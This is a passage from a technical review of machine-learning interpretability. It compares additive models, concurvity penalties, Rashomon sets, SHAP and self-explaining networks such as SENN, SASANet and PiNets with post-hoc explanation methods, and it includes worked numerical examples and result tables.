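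Chang and colleagues then tested whether the algorithms could recover known curves. They trained an additive model on real data, used it to generate new labels, and trained the other algorithms on those labels. Each algorithm did best on data from a model of its own type. Tree-based models produced sudden changes in risk at blood pressures of 175 and 225 even when the true curve was smooth. Both Agarwal and colleagues and Chang and colleagues attribute dips near these values in real data to doctors starting treatment. They may be right, but sudden changes in a tree-based curve are weak evidence for this, because tree-based models can produce them even when the labels contain no such effect.

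Chang and colleagues prefer tree-based models overall, partly because splines can predict well while smoothing over real jumps. No algorithm was best in every test, so the choice of model depends on what the user believes about the shape of the true curves.

### Purifying interactions

When two models compute the same function but divide it into components differently, a convention can determine which division to use. The usual convention is orthogonality, which requires each interaction to contain nothing that single-feature components could represent. Some models impose orthogonality during training, while Lengerich and colleagues impose it afterwards with a procedure they call purification.

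A program lays out the interaction as a table, with a row for each range of x1 and a column for each range of x2. It subtracts each row's average from that row and adds it to the component for x1, then does the same with the columns and x2. It repeats these steps until every row and column averages zero, then moves the average of each component into the constant.

The purified curves depend on the population as well as the function. Suppose the interaction is x1·x2, and each feature is independently 0 or 2 with equal probability. The row for x1 = 2 contains 0 and 4, so its average of 2 moves to the component for x1. After the same step is applied to the other row and to the columns, the remaining interaction is (x1 − 1)(x2 − 1), which is 1 where the features match and −1 where they differ. If the features were −1 or 1 instead, every row and column of x1·x2 would average zero, and the whole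 effect would stay in the interaction.

In a model of California house prices, the unpurified interaction between latitude and longitude implied that the most expensive property was in the Pacific Ocean. Purification removed this oddity and separated out the influence of the Los Angeles and San Francisco areas. In a model of intensive-care data that had fitted single features before interactions, purification barely changed the age curve but substantially changed the curve for blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function.

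The new curve for blood urea nitrogen also depended on whether the averages weighted combinations of features equally or by frequency. Weighting by frequency seems better, since frequencies describe the population the model is for, but they are hard to estimate for rare combinations. On the COMPAS data, the choice of weights considerably changed the strength of the effects. The paper is inconsistent about whether the weights also changed the effects' signs.

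### Penalising concurvity

Purification can't choose between the models for the drug dose, because they are different functions with no interactions to purify. Siems and colleagues instead change what training minimises:

loss = prediction error + λ · R

where R is the average size of the correlation between the outputs of two components, over all pairs. R is 1 for (x1, x2) and also for (5x1, −3x2), because the penalty ignores the correlation's sign. It is 0 for (2x1, 0), if a flat curve counts as uncorrelated with everything, so a NAM trained with the penalty should use only one of the two features.

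But it could just as well learn (0, 2x2). In a similar experiment with 40 random initialisations, the NAM arbitrarily used one or the other of two identical features. When the features instead had a correlation of 0.9, it was more likely to use the one that determined the outcome.

Siems and colleagues also trained 60 NAMs with the penalty and 60 without it on California house prices. Without the penalty, the contributions of the number of households and the population largely cancelled each other out, while with it both were small. Importance scores also varied less between seeds when the penalty was used. But for correlated pairs such as latitude and longitude, the scores fell into two clusters, because the model relied on one feature or the other depending on the seed. Two people using different seeds could therefore still reach opposite conclusions about which feature matters.

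The penalty also raised the average test error from about 0.58 to 0.64. Siems and colleagues consider this increase small, but it is almost as large as the gap between a NAM and an unrestricted network in the 2021 comparison on the same data (0.56 against 0.49).

Zhang and colleagues object that uncorrelated components can still depend on each other. They generated data from

min(x1, x2) − 0.1·x1 − 0.1·x2

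with a correlation of 0.9 between the features. As λ increased, the NAM's two components became less correlated but remained related in a nonlinear way, so nobody could read each feature's separate downward effect from its curve. The test is hard on the penalty, because no sum of single-feature curves equals the minimum of two features. But an experiment by Siems and colleagues with x2 = |x1| had a similar outcome without any interaction. The penalty reduced the correlation between the components from 0.92 to −0.03, yet the output of the second was roughly the absolute value of the output of the first.

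Zhang and colleagues suggest penalising a measure that also detects nonlinear dependence. This would address their example, but the choice between identical features would still be arbitrary.

### Reporting more than one model

Another response is to show the uncertainty, but the bands that Bouchiat and colleagues draw around a Bayesian NAM's curves leave out shifts between correlated features. For the model (x1, x2), such a band would exclude slopes of 2 and 5 for x1, although both fit perfectly if the slope for x2 also changes.

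Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models*, approximate the whole set of models whose loss is below a threshold, known as the Rashomon set. They divide each feature into ranges, so that every curve is a series of steps and a list w of step heights describes the model. For a fixed choice of steps, they approximate the set by an ellipsoid:

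(w − c)ᵀ Q (w − c) ≤ 1

Here c is the model at the centre, and the matrix Q sets how far each combination of heights can move before the loss gets too high. Concurvity stretches the ellipsoid along combinations that barely affect the predictions. In the example where x2 is a noisy copy of x1, with a threshold 1% above the lowest loss, the slope for x2 can be anywhere from −1 to 1 and the slope for x1 anywhere from about 1 to 3, as long as the two add up to about 2.

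Zhong and colleagues use the set to find the lowest and highest importance a feature can have in any good model. On a diabetes dataset, glucose had by far the highest minimum, so every good model in the set relied on it. They can also check whether the set contains a model that a user would prefer. The curve for blood pressure had a jump near 60, and a program took 0.04 seconds to find a good model in which the curve only fell. When they asked for specific curves without the jump, the closest good models still had a small jump.

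They also examined the sudden drop in risk near a PF ratio of 330 in intensive-care data, which earlier work had traced to missing values filled in with the average of 332. Of 10,000 models sampled from the set, 7,012 had a downward jump at the same position, and some of the others had an upward jump. But that step covered only 0.012% of the data, which would be about three patients in Chang and colleagues' version of the dataset. A step containing all the filled-in values would cover far more patients, so this result probably concerns a narrow neighbouring range and doesn't refute the earlier explanation.

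A set of models is harder to read than one model, and Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that there are too many possible choices of steps for a person to take in. In *Partial Order in Chaos*, Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021) simplify the output by reporting only statements on which all good models agree. They applied this to an additive model of house prices, allowing about $200 of extra error. For the cheapest house, the good models agreed that its low quality and small ground floor contributed most to its low price, but disagreed about whether having no garage raised or lowered the prediction.

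Laberge and colleagues had removed one feature from every strongly correlated pair, so this kind of disagreement can occur without high correlation between pairs. The predictions for that one house also ranged from $40,000 to $83,000, which shows that models with similar average errors can give very different predictions for an individual case. The choice of tolerance is a matter of judgement, and a higher tolerance admits more models, so fewer statements hold for all of them.

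### True to the model or true to the data?

A faithful explanation describes the model accurately, but it is true to the data only if it also describes the process that produced the data. An additive model's prediction is the exact sum of its terms, which guarantees only that the explanation is faithful. *Explainable Boosting Machine for Predicting Claim Severity and Frequency in Car Insurance* (2025) warns that recovering a model's effects exactly doesn't make them real or causal.

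Oh and Jin explain why improving accuracy and faithfulness can't establish that a model works the way the world does. Accuracy measures how well a model's predictions match outcomes, and faithfulness measures how well an explanation matches the model. Their argument is about post-hoc explanations of opaque models, but it applies equally to the drug example, where every model predicts perfectly and every explanation is exact. People know from outside the data that writing a different number in the chart wouldn't change the outcome. Without such knowledge, someone would have to run an experiment that changed one feature and not the other, and could use a curve to help choose the experiment.

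Some post-hoc plots describe associations in the data rather than how the model uses a feature. *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models* (Tan, Hooker and colleagues, 2018) contrasts partial dependence plots with marginal plots. A partial dependence plot sets a feature to some value for everyone and averages the outputs. A marginal plot averages the outputs only for people who have that value. For the model (2x1, 0), which ignores x2, the partial dependence plot for x2 is correctly flat, but the marginal plot rises with a slope of 2 because people with a high x2 also have a high x1.

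All the drug models have the same marginal plots, so these plots would be stable under retraining, but they wouldn't show which feature a model uses. Partial dependence does show this, so it differs between models.

### Do explanations of black boxes vary more?

Retraining also changes the explanations of black boxes, as the gradient maps from separate halves of ImageNet showed. Laberge and colleagues trained five neural networks on synthetic data in which x1 and x2 played identical roles. At a point where the two features also had the same value, x2 had the higher SHAP score in four networks. x1 had the higher score in the fifth, which had the second-lowest error of the five.

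Balfaqih and Arief (2026), in *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, retrained each of six models 20 times to predict whether medical shipments would travel by air, and compared the SHAP rankings of 47 features between runs. Logistic regression, which is additive on the logit scale, had the most stable full ranking, with an average rank correlation of 0.92. Two tree ensembles that allow interactions averaged 0.76 and 0.79.

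Comparing only the five most important features changed how the models ranked on stability. The tree ensembles were the most stable, with average overlaps of 0.76 and 0.80 (1 means the same five features every time), while one neural network had only 0.38. The full ranking includes many features that barely matter, whose order in the tree ensembles was mostly noise. The top five matter more to someone who reports only the main reasons for a prediction, so this study doesn't favour the additive model for that purpose.

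Gan, Zikry and Allen (2025), in *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?*, compared linear models with post-hoc methods, including saliency maps and integrated gradients, across many resampled training sets. No method was consistently the most stable, and more accurate models didn't have more stable explanations. Neither study included a NAM, whose curves have much more freedom than straight lines to shift effects from one feature to another.

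Additive models make the variation in explanations easier to measure. If the curves are weighted sums of fixed functions and the loss is squared error, the set of near-optimal models is exactly an ellipsoid, and Laberge and colleagues give a formula for the lowest and highest contribution a feature can have across that set. For ordinary neural networks, researchers usually have to retrain many times and may still miss a good model whose explanation differs from the rest.

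## Which explanations did better when the two kinds were compared?

An explanation's score depends partly on the model being explained, so it is hard to compare an additive model's built-in explanation fairly with a post-hoc explanation of a black box. Suppose an additive model reaches a logit of 3 by adding 0.3 from each of ten features, while a black box gets almost all of the same logit from one feature. Deleting the top-ranked feature lowers the additive model's logit by 0.3 and the black box's by about 3. A deletion test would score the black box's explanation about ten times higher, even if both explanations rank the features correctly.

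Stability scores have the same problem. Dividing all of a model's outputs by ten also divides its gradients by ten, so its gradient maps look ten times more stable by the local Lipschitz estimate. The position paper *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) therefore treats stability as a joint property of the model and the explanation method.

Some researchers run post-hoc methods on a single model whose contributions they know and check whether the methods recover them. A post-hoc method can at best tie with the model's own explanation in this test, because the model's contributions are the right answer by definition. Other researchers train a self-explaining network and a black box on the same data and score each model's explanation. This is closer to the choice a developer faces, but a better score may come from differences between the models rather than between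 the explanation methods.

### Recovering contributions that are already known

In *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, Carmichael and Scheirer (2023) tested five post-hoc methods that give each feature a score: LIME, SHAP, partial dependence, MAPLE and SHAPR. MAPLE fits a linear model to the training examples that a random forest treats as most similar to the input, and SHAPR is a version of SHAP that allows for correlated features. They ran all five on the same models, mostly with default settings.

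They generated 2,000 formulas with between 2 and 1,024 features by randomly combining operations such as squares, logarithms and products. They also trained spline models and sums of small neural networks on three tabular datasets: Boston house prices, COMPAS and the HELOC loan data. For images, they used shrunken pictures of four handwritten digits and a convolutional network whose filters each covered only two pixels, so its output was still a sum of small terms.

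Some of these models contain interactions, but the explanation methods return one score per feature. Carmichael and Scheirer's matching algorithm links each term of the model to every term of the explanation that shares a feature with it, then groups all connected terms. It compares each group's total in the model with its total in the explanation.

Suppose we add the term x1·x2 to the small example f(x1, x2) = 2·min(x1, 1) − x2². All the terms then fall into one group, which totals 4 at (3, 1). The scores (4, 0) and (0, 4) both match this total, so the comparison doesn't test how a method divides an interaction. Carmichael and Scheirer report a separate measure of how closely the groups correspond, which is 0.75 out of 1 here. Readers can use it to see when a method gets a good result only because the groups are large.

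They also had to convert the scores to the same units. They multiplied each slope from LIME and MAPLE by the feature's value, and added the true average contribution back to the SHAP and SHAPR scores, which measure differences from the average. The table shows the average cosine distance between the vectors of true and explained contributions. This distance is 0 if the vectors point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles.

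| Dataset and model | Partial dependence | LIME | MAPLE | SHAP | SHAPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston, splines | 0.340 | 0.709 | 0.652 | 0.001 | 0.111 |
| Boston, networks | 0.278 | 0.182 | 0.431 | 0.001 | 0.209 |
| COMPAS, splines | 0.821 | 0.781 | 0.863 | 0.000 | – |
| COMPAS, networks | 0.328 | 0.062 | 0.274 | 0.001 | – |
| HELOC, splines | 0.795 | 0.949 | 0.962 | 0.003 | – |
| HELOC, networks | 0.761 | 0.193 | 0.270 | 0.001 | – |
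| Digits, convolutional | 0.660 | 0.253 | 0.318 | 0.049 | 0.175 |

SHAP's error was at most 0.003 on the tabular data, while LIME's was as high as 0.949. The difference could matter in an audit. For example, one feature in the Boston data is derived from the proportion of Black residents in each town. SHAP closely matched the network's curve for this feature, LIME recovered little more than the curve's average, and MAPLE missed the effect altogether.

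Some of the large errors reflect what the scores measure more than how well the methods work. A slope multiplied by a feature's value equals the feature's contribution only if the curve is a straight line through zero. The partial dependence of an additive model equals the component plus a constant, so its poor results probably come largely from leaving that constant in.

Carmichael and Scheirer didn't test gradient methods, but their measure is easy to apply to the small example, where the true contributions at (3, 1) are (2, −1).

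| Method | Scores for x1 and x2 | Cosine distance |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0, −2 | 0.55 |
| SmoothGrad times input, σ = 1 | 0.14, −2 | 0.49 |
| SmoothGrad times input, σ = 2 | 0.95, −2 | 0.21 |
| Integrated gradients | 2, −1 | 0 |

An exact gradient thus gets an error of 0.55 here, in the same range as many of LIME's.

On the 2,000 formulas, the errors of all five methods grew with the number of features, the number of interactions and the number of features in each interaction. SHAP again did best overall, but it was far from exact on some formulas. For

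x1 + e^x4 + log(x1·x4) + x4/x1

its average cosine distance was 0.492. The methods also failed to explain some of the formulas at all, for instance because they altered a feature to a value where the formula had no valid output. SHAP explained 91% of them and LIME only 39%. LIME's average error even seemed to improve as features were added, but only because it had managed the simpler formulas among the large ones.

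Carmichael and Scheirer answer their title's question with a nuanced "no", and argue that a method that fails on these models shouldn't be expected to work on a black box with more interactions. That seems right, but a method that succeeds on these models won't necessarily work on such a black box. SHAP succeeds on additive models because of their form.

### Why SHAP recovers an additive model

SHAP averages over background data and switches features to their actual values one at a time. Let v(S) be the average output when the features in S have their actual values and the others have values drawn from the data. In an additive model without interactions,

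v(S) = β0 + (sum of fi(xi) for features in S) + (sum of the averages of fi for the others)

Adding feature i to S changes only that feature's term:

v(S with i) − v(S) = fi(xi) − average of fi

This difference is the same for every S, so SHAP leaves it unchanged when it averages over all the orders in which the features could be added. For the small model and the four data points used earlier, (0, 0), (0, 1), (3, 0) and (3, 1), the SHAP scores at (3, 1) are therefore 1 and −0.5, the same as the model's centred scores.

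Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, prove this as a special case of a more general result. It holds even for strongly correlated features, provided that SHAP draws the missing values independently of the values it has fixed, which is called interventional SHAP. They also ran the standard software on an additive model of travel data, and its scores for one feature lay almost exactly on the model's curve.

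Observational SHAP instead draws the missing values from cases that share the fixed values, and then the result can fail. For example, the drug model (2x1, 0) ignores the charted dose x2, which always equals the true dose x1. If the average dose in the data is 0 after centring, interventional SHAP gives the correct scores of 2 and 0 at (1, 1). Observational SHAP gives 1 and 1, because knowing either dose gives the other. This may be why SHAPR, which estimates such conditional distributions, did worse than SHAP on the Boston data. It can't explain SHAPR's errors on the random formulas, whose features were independent.

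When a model has interactions, SHAP divides each one equally among its features:

score of i = fi + ½ · (pair terms containing i) + ⅓ · (triplet terms containing i) + …

The terms here come from a particular decomposition that Bordt and von Luxburg derive from v. For the small model with the extra term x1·x2 and the same four data points, the pair term is 0.75 at (3, 1). Half of it goes to each feature, which brings the scores to 2.125 for x1 and 0.625 for x2. The score of 2.125 alone doesn't show that 0.375 of it came from an interaction. A feature can even get a score of zero because it takes part in several interactions whose effects cancel.

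Bordt and von Luxburg therefore propose n-Shapley values, which report separate terms for groups of up to n features. If n is at least the number of features in the model's largest interaction, these values recover the whole additive decomposition. But estimating them quickly gets harder as more features interact. In a test with checkerboard patterns, they could measure a three-feature interaction precisely with enough samples. They could reliably detect a seven-feature interaction, but measuring it precisely would have taken an impractical number of samples.

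The equal division also affects how to interpret Carmichael and Scheirer's results. Within each of their groups, exact interventional SHAP scores must add up to the model's terms minus the average of those terms, so exact scores would pass the test however many interactions the model had. SHAP's errors presumably come from approximations, such as trying only some sets of features and replacing the background data with a limited number of cluster centres. The test is therefore weak evidence on whether dividing an interaction equally explains the model faithfully.

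### A study with worse results for SHAP

Sun, Sudjianto and Zhang found much lower agreement in *Evaluating Perturbation-based Post-hoc Explainer Fidelity Using Inherently Interpretable Models*. They trained four kinds of model on ten real datasets: spline models without interactions, explainable boosting machines and GAMI-Nets with up to ten interactions each, and small ReLU networks. For 50 test inputs per model, they ranked the features by the size of their exact contributions and compared this ranking with those from LIME and KernelSHAP, the version of SHAP that works with any model. They measured agreement with a rank correlation that weights the top features more heavily and equals 1 for identical rankings.

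KernelSHAP's correlation with the spline models ranged from −0.01 on aquatic toxicity data to 0.77 on steel industry data. These models had no interactions, so the correlation should have been close to 1 on every dataset. On eight of the nine datasets where the spline model could be trained, KernelSHAP agreed with it less than with any of the other three models.

The most likely reason is that the two rankings measured different quantities. Adam Sun and colleagues don't report how they centred the exact contributions, and centring can change a ranking. Suppose one component is 5 at the input and averages 4.9, while another is 1 and averages 0. The first ranks higher by raw value, but SHAP subtracts the averages, so the first scores 0.1 and the second scores 1. For classifiers, running SHAP on the probability instead of the logit would also stop its scores from matching the exact contributions.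 These results therefore don't refute the proof, but they show how easily a user could compare numbers that need not match.

Their test on ReLU networks is more clearly biased. A ReLU network divides the possible inputs into regions and is exactly linear within each one. They extracted the linear formula for the region around each input and treated it as the true explanation. On German credit data, they varied the strength of a training penalty to produce networks with between 11 and 634 regions. With 634 regions, LIME put only 13% of the true top five features in the right position, and SHAP 19%. As the number of regions grew, the share of top features that had the same rank and sign in both LIME and SHAP fell from 82% to 24%.

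The coefficients of the local formula are the gradient, so gradient saliency would score perfectly on a test that ranked features by those coefficients. A method that correctly measures the effect of removing a feature would score worse as the network becomes more curved. In the small example, the local coefficients at (3, 1) are (0, −2), so the true contributions (2, −1) would be marked wrong. The falling scores show that explanations of strongly curved networks depend more on which question one asks, and those explanations may also be less accurate.

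### Self-explaining networks in 2018

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola compared their self-explaining neural network (SENN) with post-hoc methods on handwritten digits, COMPAS and several small tabular datasets. Their comparison included LIME, SHAP, gradient saliency, gradient times input and integrated gradients. It also included occlusion, which hides parts of the input, and layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output back through the network and divides it among the units of each layer. They report that SENN's explanations were more faithful and more stable, but they didn't test the two kinds of explanation in the same way.

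To measure faithfulness on the tabular data, they removed one feature at a time and correlated the drops in the predicted class's probability with the feature scores from SENN, LIME and SHAP. In SENN, they removed a feature by setting its coefficient to zero. They consider this more reliable than altering the input. A black box has no such term to delete, so testers have to alter its input by blacking out pixels or filling in an average.

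But deleting a term matches SENN's additive form so closely that the test can miss serious errors. In the earlier example f(x1, x2) = x1·x2 at (2, 3), the terms can be (6, 0) or (0, 6), although setting either input to zero lowers the output by 6. Deleting the terms one at a time gives a perfect correlation for both explanations, even though x1 is the only important feature in the first and x2 is the only one in the second. SENN's training penalty discourages coefficients that produce such terms, but this test would not detect them.

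The stability measure was a variant of the local Lipschitz estimate:

largest value of ‖θ(x) − θ(x′)‖ / ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ over nearby inputs x′

where θ is the list of coefficients and h the list of concepts. For the post-hoc methods, they used the attribution scores in place of θ and the raw input in place of h. This makes no difference on the tabular data, where SENN's concepts are the raw features. With learned concepts, it can change the result a great deal. If a network makes every concept ten times larger and every coefficient ten times smaller, its predictions stay the same but its stability ratio falls by a factor of 100.

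They also searched for the worst neighbour differently for SENN than for the other methods. SENN's coefficients are differentiable, so they used backpropagation to find the input change that altered the coefficients most. For the other methods, they used Bayesian optimisation, the trial-by-trial search described earlier, with 40 trials for LIME and 200 for the rest. Backpropagation is usually the stronger search, so this difference probably made SENN look *less* stable than it would have under the same search as the others. SENN was still clearly the most stable method on all the datasets.

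A different choice, running LIME and SHAP with only 100 samples per explanation, favoured SENN. The resulting sampling noise raises the ratio for very close neighbours, as it probably did for SmoothGrad in OpenXAI.

In one demonstration, adding slight noise to a digit changed a convolutional network's probability by no more than 0.0001 but changed the post-hoc maps considerably. This suggests the maps are unstable, but SENN's advantage comes more from its training penalty than from its built-in coefficients. Without the penalty, SENN's own explanations of slightly altered digits varied widely and sometimes contradicted each other. In the COMPAS data, the penalty also made explanations more consistent between two people who differed only in the race variable.

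When the concepts are the raw features, the penalty pushes θ(x) towards the gradient of f. If the two match exactly, SENN's explanation is gradient saliency, and anyone could compute it after training without using the coefficients. The 2018 comparison can't separate the benefit of a smoother model from that of a built-in explanation. A fair test of the built-in explanation would run gradient saliency on the same SENN, or train the black box with a similar penalty.

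### A network that computes its own Shapley values

Post-hoc methods and a built-in explanation can be compared on the same model if the model isn't additive in its individual features. *Towards Faithful Neural Network Intrinsic Interpretation with Shapley Additive Self-Attribution* (Sun, Zhu and Xiong, 2023) introduces such a model, SASANet. Its prediction is a sum of one term per feature, and each term can depend on all the features, as in a SENN, but training pushes the terms towards Shapley values instead of gradients.

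SASANet has two modules. During training, one module receives the features in random order and estimates how much each new feature adds to the prediction from the earlier ones. After each step, the running total is trained to predict the label from the features seen so far. The other module receives all the features at once and learns each feature's average contribution over many orders. The model's prediction is the sum of these averages.

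Suppose the running total is 0 with neither feature, 2 with x1 alone, −1 with x2 alone and 4 with both. If x1 comes first, it adds 2 and then x2 adds 2. If x2 comes first, it adds −1 and then x1 adds 5. SASANet should learn each feature's average contribution across the two orders, which is 3.5 for x1 and 0.5 for x2. Ying Sun and colleagues prove that the terms converge to the Shapley values of the network's own output if the network is flexible enough and enough orders are sampled.

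Because SASANet trains on incomplete inputs, a test can remove features without creating inputs unlike those in training. Ying Sun and colleagues compared three explanations of the same SASANet by removing the features each ranked highest. The explanations were SASANet's own terms, KernelSHAP, and FastSHAP, which trains a second network to estimate Shapley values. The table shows SASANet's AUC after removing the top five features of each test case, where lower is better.

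| Dataset | SASANet's own terms | KernelSHAP | FastSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 0.880 | 0.923 | 0.943 |
| Particle collisions | 0.616 | 0.746 | – |
| Card fraud | 0.904 | 0.936 | 0.966 |

SASANet's terms also did better in most comparisons when the test started with no features and added the top ones. On the fraud data, KernelSHAP was slightly ahead when only the top feature was added (0.940 against 0.933, where higher is better), and the two methods tied when the top two were added.

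On the collision data, adding a second feature unexpectedly lowered the AUC of the features SASANet chose from 0.756 to 0.659. The test picks features separately for each case after the network has seen all of them, so the choice of feature may reveal information about the class, which would inflate the single-feature score.

Ying Sun and colleagues also compared the scores directly with Shapley values estimated from 10,000 random orders for each of 1,000 test cases. KernelSHAP's typical error was between 0.35 and 0.51, while SASANet's was at most about 0.11, even after they shifted the inputs away from the training data. SASANet explained the 1,000 cases in 0.3 seconds or less, which they report was on average more than 200 times faster than KernelSHAP.

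However, the methods were estimating different quantities. Ying Sun and colleagues defined the correct values from SASANet's own predictions on incomplete inputs. KernelSHAP instead fills in missing features with background values, so even exact KernelSHAP values would have differed from the ones they defined as correct.

For one particle collision, KernelSHAP gave one feature a score of −6.26 and a related feature 6.14, while none of SASANet's terms exceeded 0.7. Ying Sun and colleagues think KernelSHAP exaggerated these opposing scores by ignoring the dependence between features. They may be right about what the data support, but the scores could still correctly describe how the network responds when one of the two features changes and the other doesn't.

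The reference values were calculated post hoc, by running the trained network on many subsets of the features. A post-hoc method can therefore match or improve on SASANet's built-in explanation if it removes features in the same way and runs for long enough. SASANet's main advantages are its speed and its predictions on incomplete inputs, which make the calculation meaningful. The journal version, *Toward Faithful Neural Network Intrinsic Interpretation With Shapley Additive Self-Attribution* (2025), still presents SASANet's explanations as more accurate and more efficient than post-hoc ones.

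### Pseudo-linear image models and Grad-CAM

In image models, a built-in explanation did not always beat a post-hoc one. Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026), in *Aligned explanations in neural networks*, introduced PiNets, which multiply each pixel by a coefficient and add up the results:

f(x) = a + π1(x)·x1 + π2(x)·x2 + …

An encoder extracts information from the whole image, and a decoder turns it into the map of coefficients π(x). The model is "pseudo-linear" because it looks like a linear model but its coefficients change with the image. It has the same form as a SENN with raw pixels as concepts.

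Researchers generated simple images of squares, circles and triangles in various shades of grey, and trained networks to detect whether an image contained at least one triangle. For comparison, they trained convolutional networks with the same encoder design and explained them with Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM weights each grid of numbers from one of a network's later layers by the average gradient of the class score, then adds the weighted grids to make a coarse map.

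They trained 30 networks of each type. Every run had 1,000 images, new starting weights and the same rules for when to stop. Both types of network reached high accuracy, so predictive performance was roughly equal. The detection score for the maps was

(average share of triangle pixels highlighted) × (average share of other pixels left out)

A map that highlights everything scores 1 × 0 = 0.

Without further processing, PiNet maps scored higher than Grad-CAM maps. Lobet and Chiaromonte then converted each map to black and white, using the cut-off that gave the highest detection score on the test images, and Grad-CAM did better than the standard PiNet. PiNets caught up when the researchers averaged ten of them, or trained a PiNet to produce a similar map from only the parts of the image that its first map had highlighted.

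Finding the best cut-off requires correct maps, which people rarely have, so the researchers also measured how wide a range of cut-offs gave acceptable results. On this measure, Grad-CAM did very well for detection scores of 0.5 and 0.75, and the standard PiNet did slightly worse. For a score of 0.9, Grad-CAM's range was comparatively narrow, and the PiNets that reached this level were easier to tune.

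The best results came from PiNets that were also trained on 25 correct maps. Their maps were close to perfect after thresholding. Grad-CAM was not given any correct maps, so this result mainly shows that people can train a built-in explanation directly, which is harder to do with a post-hoc one.

A failed version of the PiNet, with an unsuitable decoder, classified the images accurately but produced maps that looked random, even though its terms still added up exactly to the output. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* uses *nativeness* to mean that the variables in an explanation are part of the computation that produces the output, and lists this as a separate condition from predicting the effect of a change. The failed PiNet's coefficients were native, but the encoder could have computed the answer and encoded it only in their total.

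Lobet and Chiaromonte tested whether each map contains enough information for the network's prediction by multiplying the image by the map and giving the result back to the network. If it does, the prediction should stay the same. The failed PiNet's accuracy collapsed, while the averaged PiNets lost the least accuracy and varied the least between runs. This sufficiency test is closer to faithfulness than the detection score, which measures whether a map finds triangles, because a network could conceivably recognise triangles from their corners alone.

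They also trained a PiNet on satellite images to predict how much of each image was flooded. Its training data gave the total flooded areas but no flood maps, yet its coefficients located much of the water. Their overlap with hand-drawn maps was 0.26, compared with 0.33 for a network with the same architecture trained on the maps. Predicting an area constrains the coefficients more than predicting a yes-or-no answer does. This part of the study did not include a post-hoc method.

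### Where SmoothGrad fits in

None of these comparisons included SmoothGrad, so the evidence about it comes mostly from comparisons among post-hoc methods. In the results Mumuni and Mumuni review, SmoothGrad, the related method NoiseGrad, and occlusion often score relatively well on faithfulness measures, while integrated gradients and gradient times input do not. They also warn that these measures give inconsistent results across models, datasets and stages of training. Hooker and colleagues found that plain SmoothGrad did worse than the single maps it averages once they retrained the network, so its ranking depends on the test.

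Running SmoothGrad on a self-explaining neural network (SENN) would help separate the effect of the model from that of the explanation method. If SENN's penalty has made the gradient nearly constant around an input, averaging the gradient over noisy copies of that input should barely change it, so SENN's coefficients, gradient saliency and SmoothGrad should all agree. On an ordinary network, where the gradient can change sharply between nearby inputs, gradient saliency and SmoothGrad can differ a lot. If a study compared SENN only with SmoothGrad on an ordinary network, any advantage it found for the built-in explanation might come entirely from the smoother model.

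## What does additivity cost in accuracy, and how far does it scale?

An exact explanation is of little use if the model isn't accurate enough. On tabular data, additive models usually predict almost as well as unrestricted ones. Summing single-feature terms works badly on images and text, so researchers have looked for larger units to sum, such as groups of image patches or concepts inside a network.

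### Tabular data

In *GAM(e) changer or not?*, Zschech, Weinzierl and colleagues (2022) compared five additive models with six other models on 12 datasets with 205 to 103,904 rows and 8 to 99 features. The additive models were splines, explainable boosting machines, NAMs, GAMI-Nets and ExNN. The other six included linear regression, random forests, XGBoost and ordinary neural networks.

Seven of the tasks were yes-or-no classifications, scored by F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms and is 1 for a perfect classifier. The best interpretable model's F1 was never more than 0.012 below that of the best black box. On each of the five regression tasks, the explainable boosting machine had the lowest error of the interpretable models, and on two it had the lowest error of all the models. Zschech and colleagues conclude that there is no strict trade-off between interpretability and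 accuracy on tabular data.

This seems right for most of Zschech and colleagues' datasets but not all. On bike rentals, the boosting machine's error was 0.060, which is 46% higher than XGBoost's 0.041, though they describe the scores as very close. On airline data, the best interpretable model was the ExNN (0.951 against 0.963 for XGBoost). Each of its curves takes a mixture of all the features as input, and they say that such a curve is hard to interpret when many features are involved.

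The models ran at their default or recommended settings, and the NAM overfitted so badly that its curves were too jagged to read. This is a reason to tune NAMs carefully, but it doesn't show how well a tuned NAM can perform. The best additive model varied between datasets, so a developer may have to try several to match the best results.

Explainable boosting machines and GAMI-Nets can include terms for pairs of features, so the comparison doesn't show how much accuracy a model loses by having no interactions. Two earlier results are more informative. On the forest data of Radenovic and colleagues, adding pairs closed about 65% of the accuracy gap between a model with only single-feature terms and an unrestricted network, and adding triplets closed about 96%. On the intensive-care data of Bouchiat and colleagues, ten pairs closed about 60% of a gap of only one percentage point. More recently,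 Refaeli and colleagues reported that their models with interactions were significantly more accurate than standard NAMs across nine tabular benchmarks, although interactions can make the smallest sufficient explanation as hard to find as in an unrestricted network.

### Why single pixels and words are not enough

A NAM for photographs would have one curve for each pixel. A pixel of a given brightness near the corner would add the same amount to the score for "dog" whether it was part of a dog, a lawn or the sky. If the dog moved slightly to the left, the model would have to detect it using a different set of curves. Adding terms for pairs of pixels wouldn't help much, because a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 1.26 billion pairs, and two pixels give little more information about what it shows than one.

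A single word carries more meaning than a single pixel, but words also change each other's meaning. Suppose a model must give the phrases "good" and "not bad" a score of 1, and "bad" and "not good" a score of −1. If each word contributes a fixed amount, "good" must contribute 1 and "bad" −1. Then "not" must contribute −2 to turn "good" into "not good", but +2 to turn "bad" into "not bad", so no sum of single-word terms can score all four phrases correctly.

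### A lower bound for single-feature scores

You, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Sum-of-Parts*, turn this problem into a theorem. They consider models that split each prediction into contributions from sets of features, and ask how well the contributions can match the effect of removing features from the true function. If a_i is the contribution of feature i, the deletion error for a set S is

| f(x) − f(x without S) − (sum of a_i for features in S) |

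They add this up over every possible set S and look for the contributions with the smallest total.

Take the product of three features, x1·x2·x3, where every feature is 1 and the baseline is 0. Removing one or more features always lowers the output from 1 to 0, a fall of 1. The best possible contributions are 1/2 each. Adding them gives the correct fall for each of the three pairs, but gives 1/2 for each single feature and 1.5 for all three together. Those four errors of 1/2 add up to 2. The same calculation for other products gives the following results.

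| Features in the product | Possible deletions | Smallest total error | Average error per deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 7 | 2 | 0.29 |
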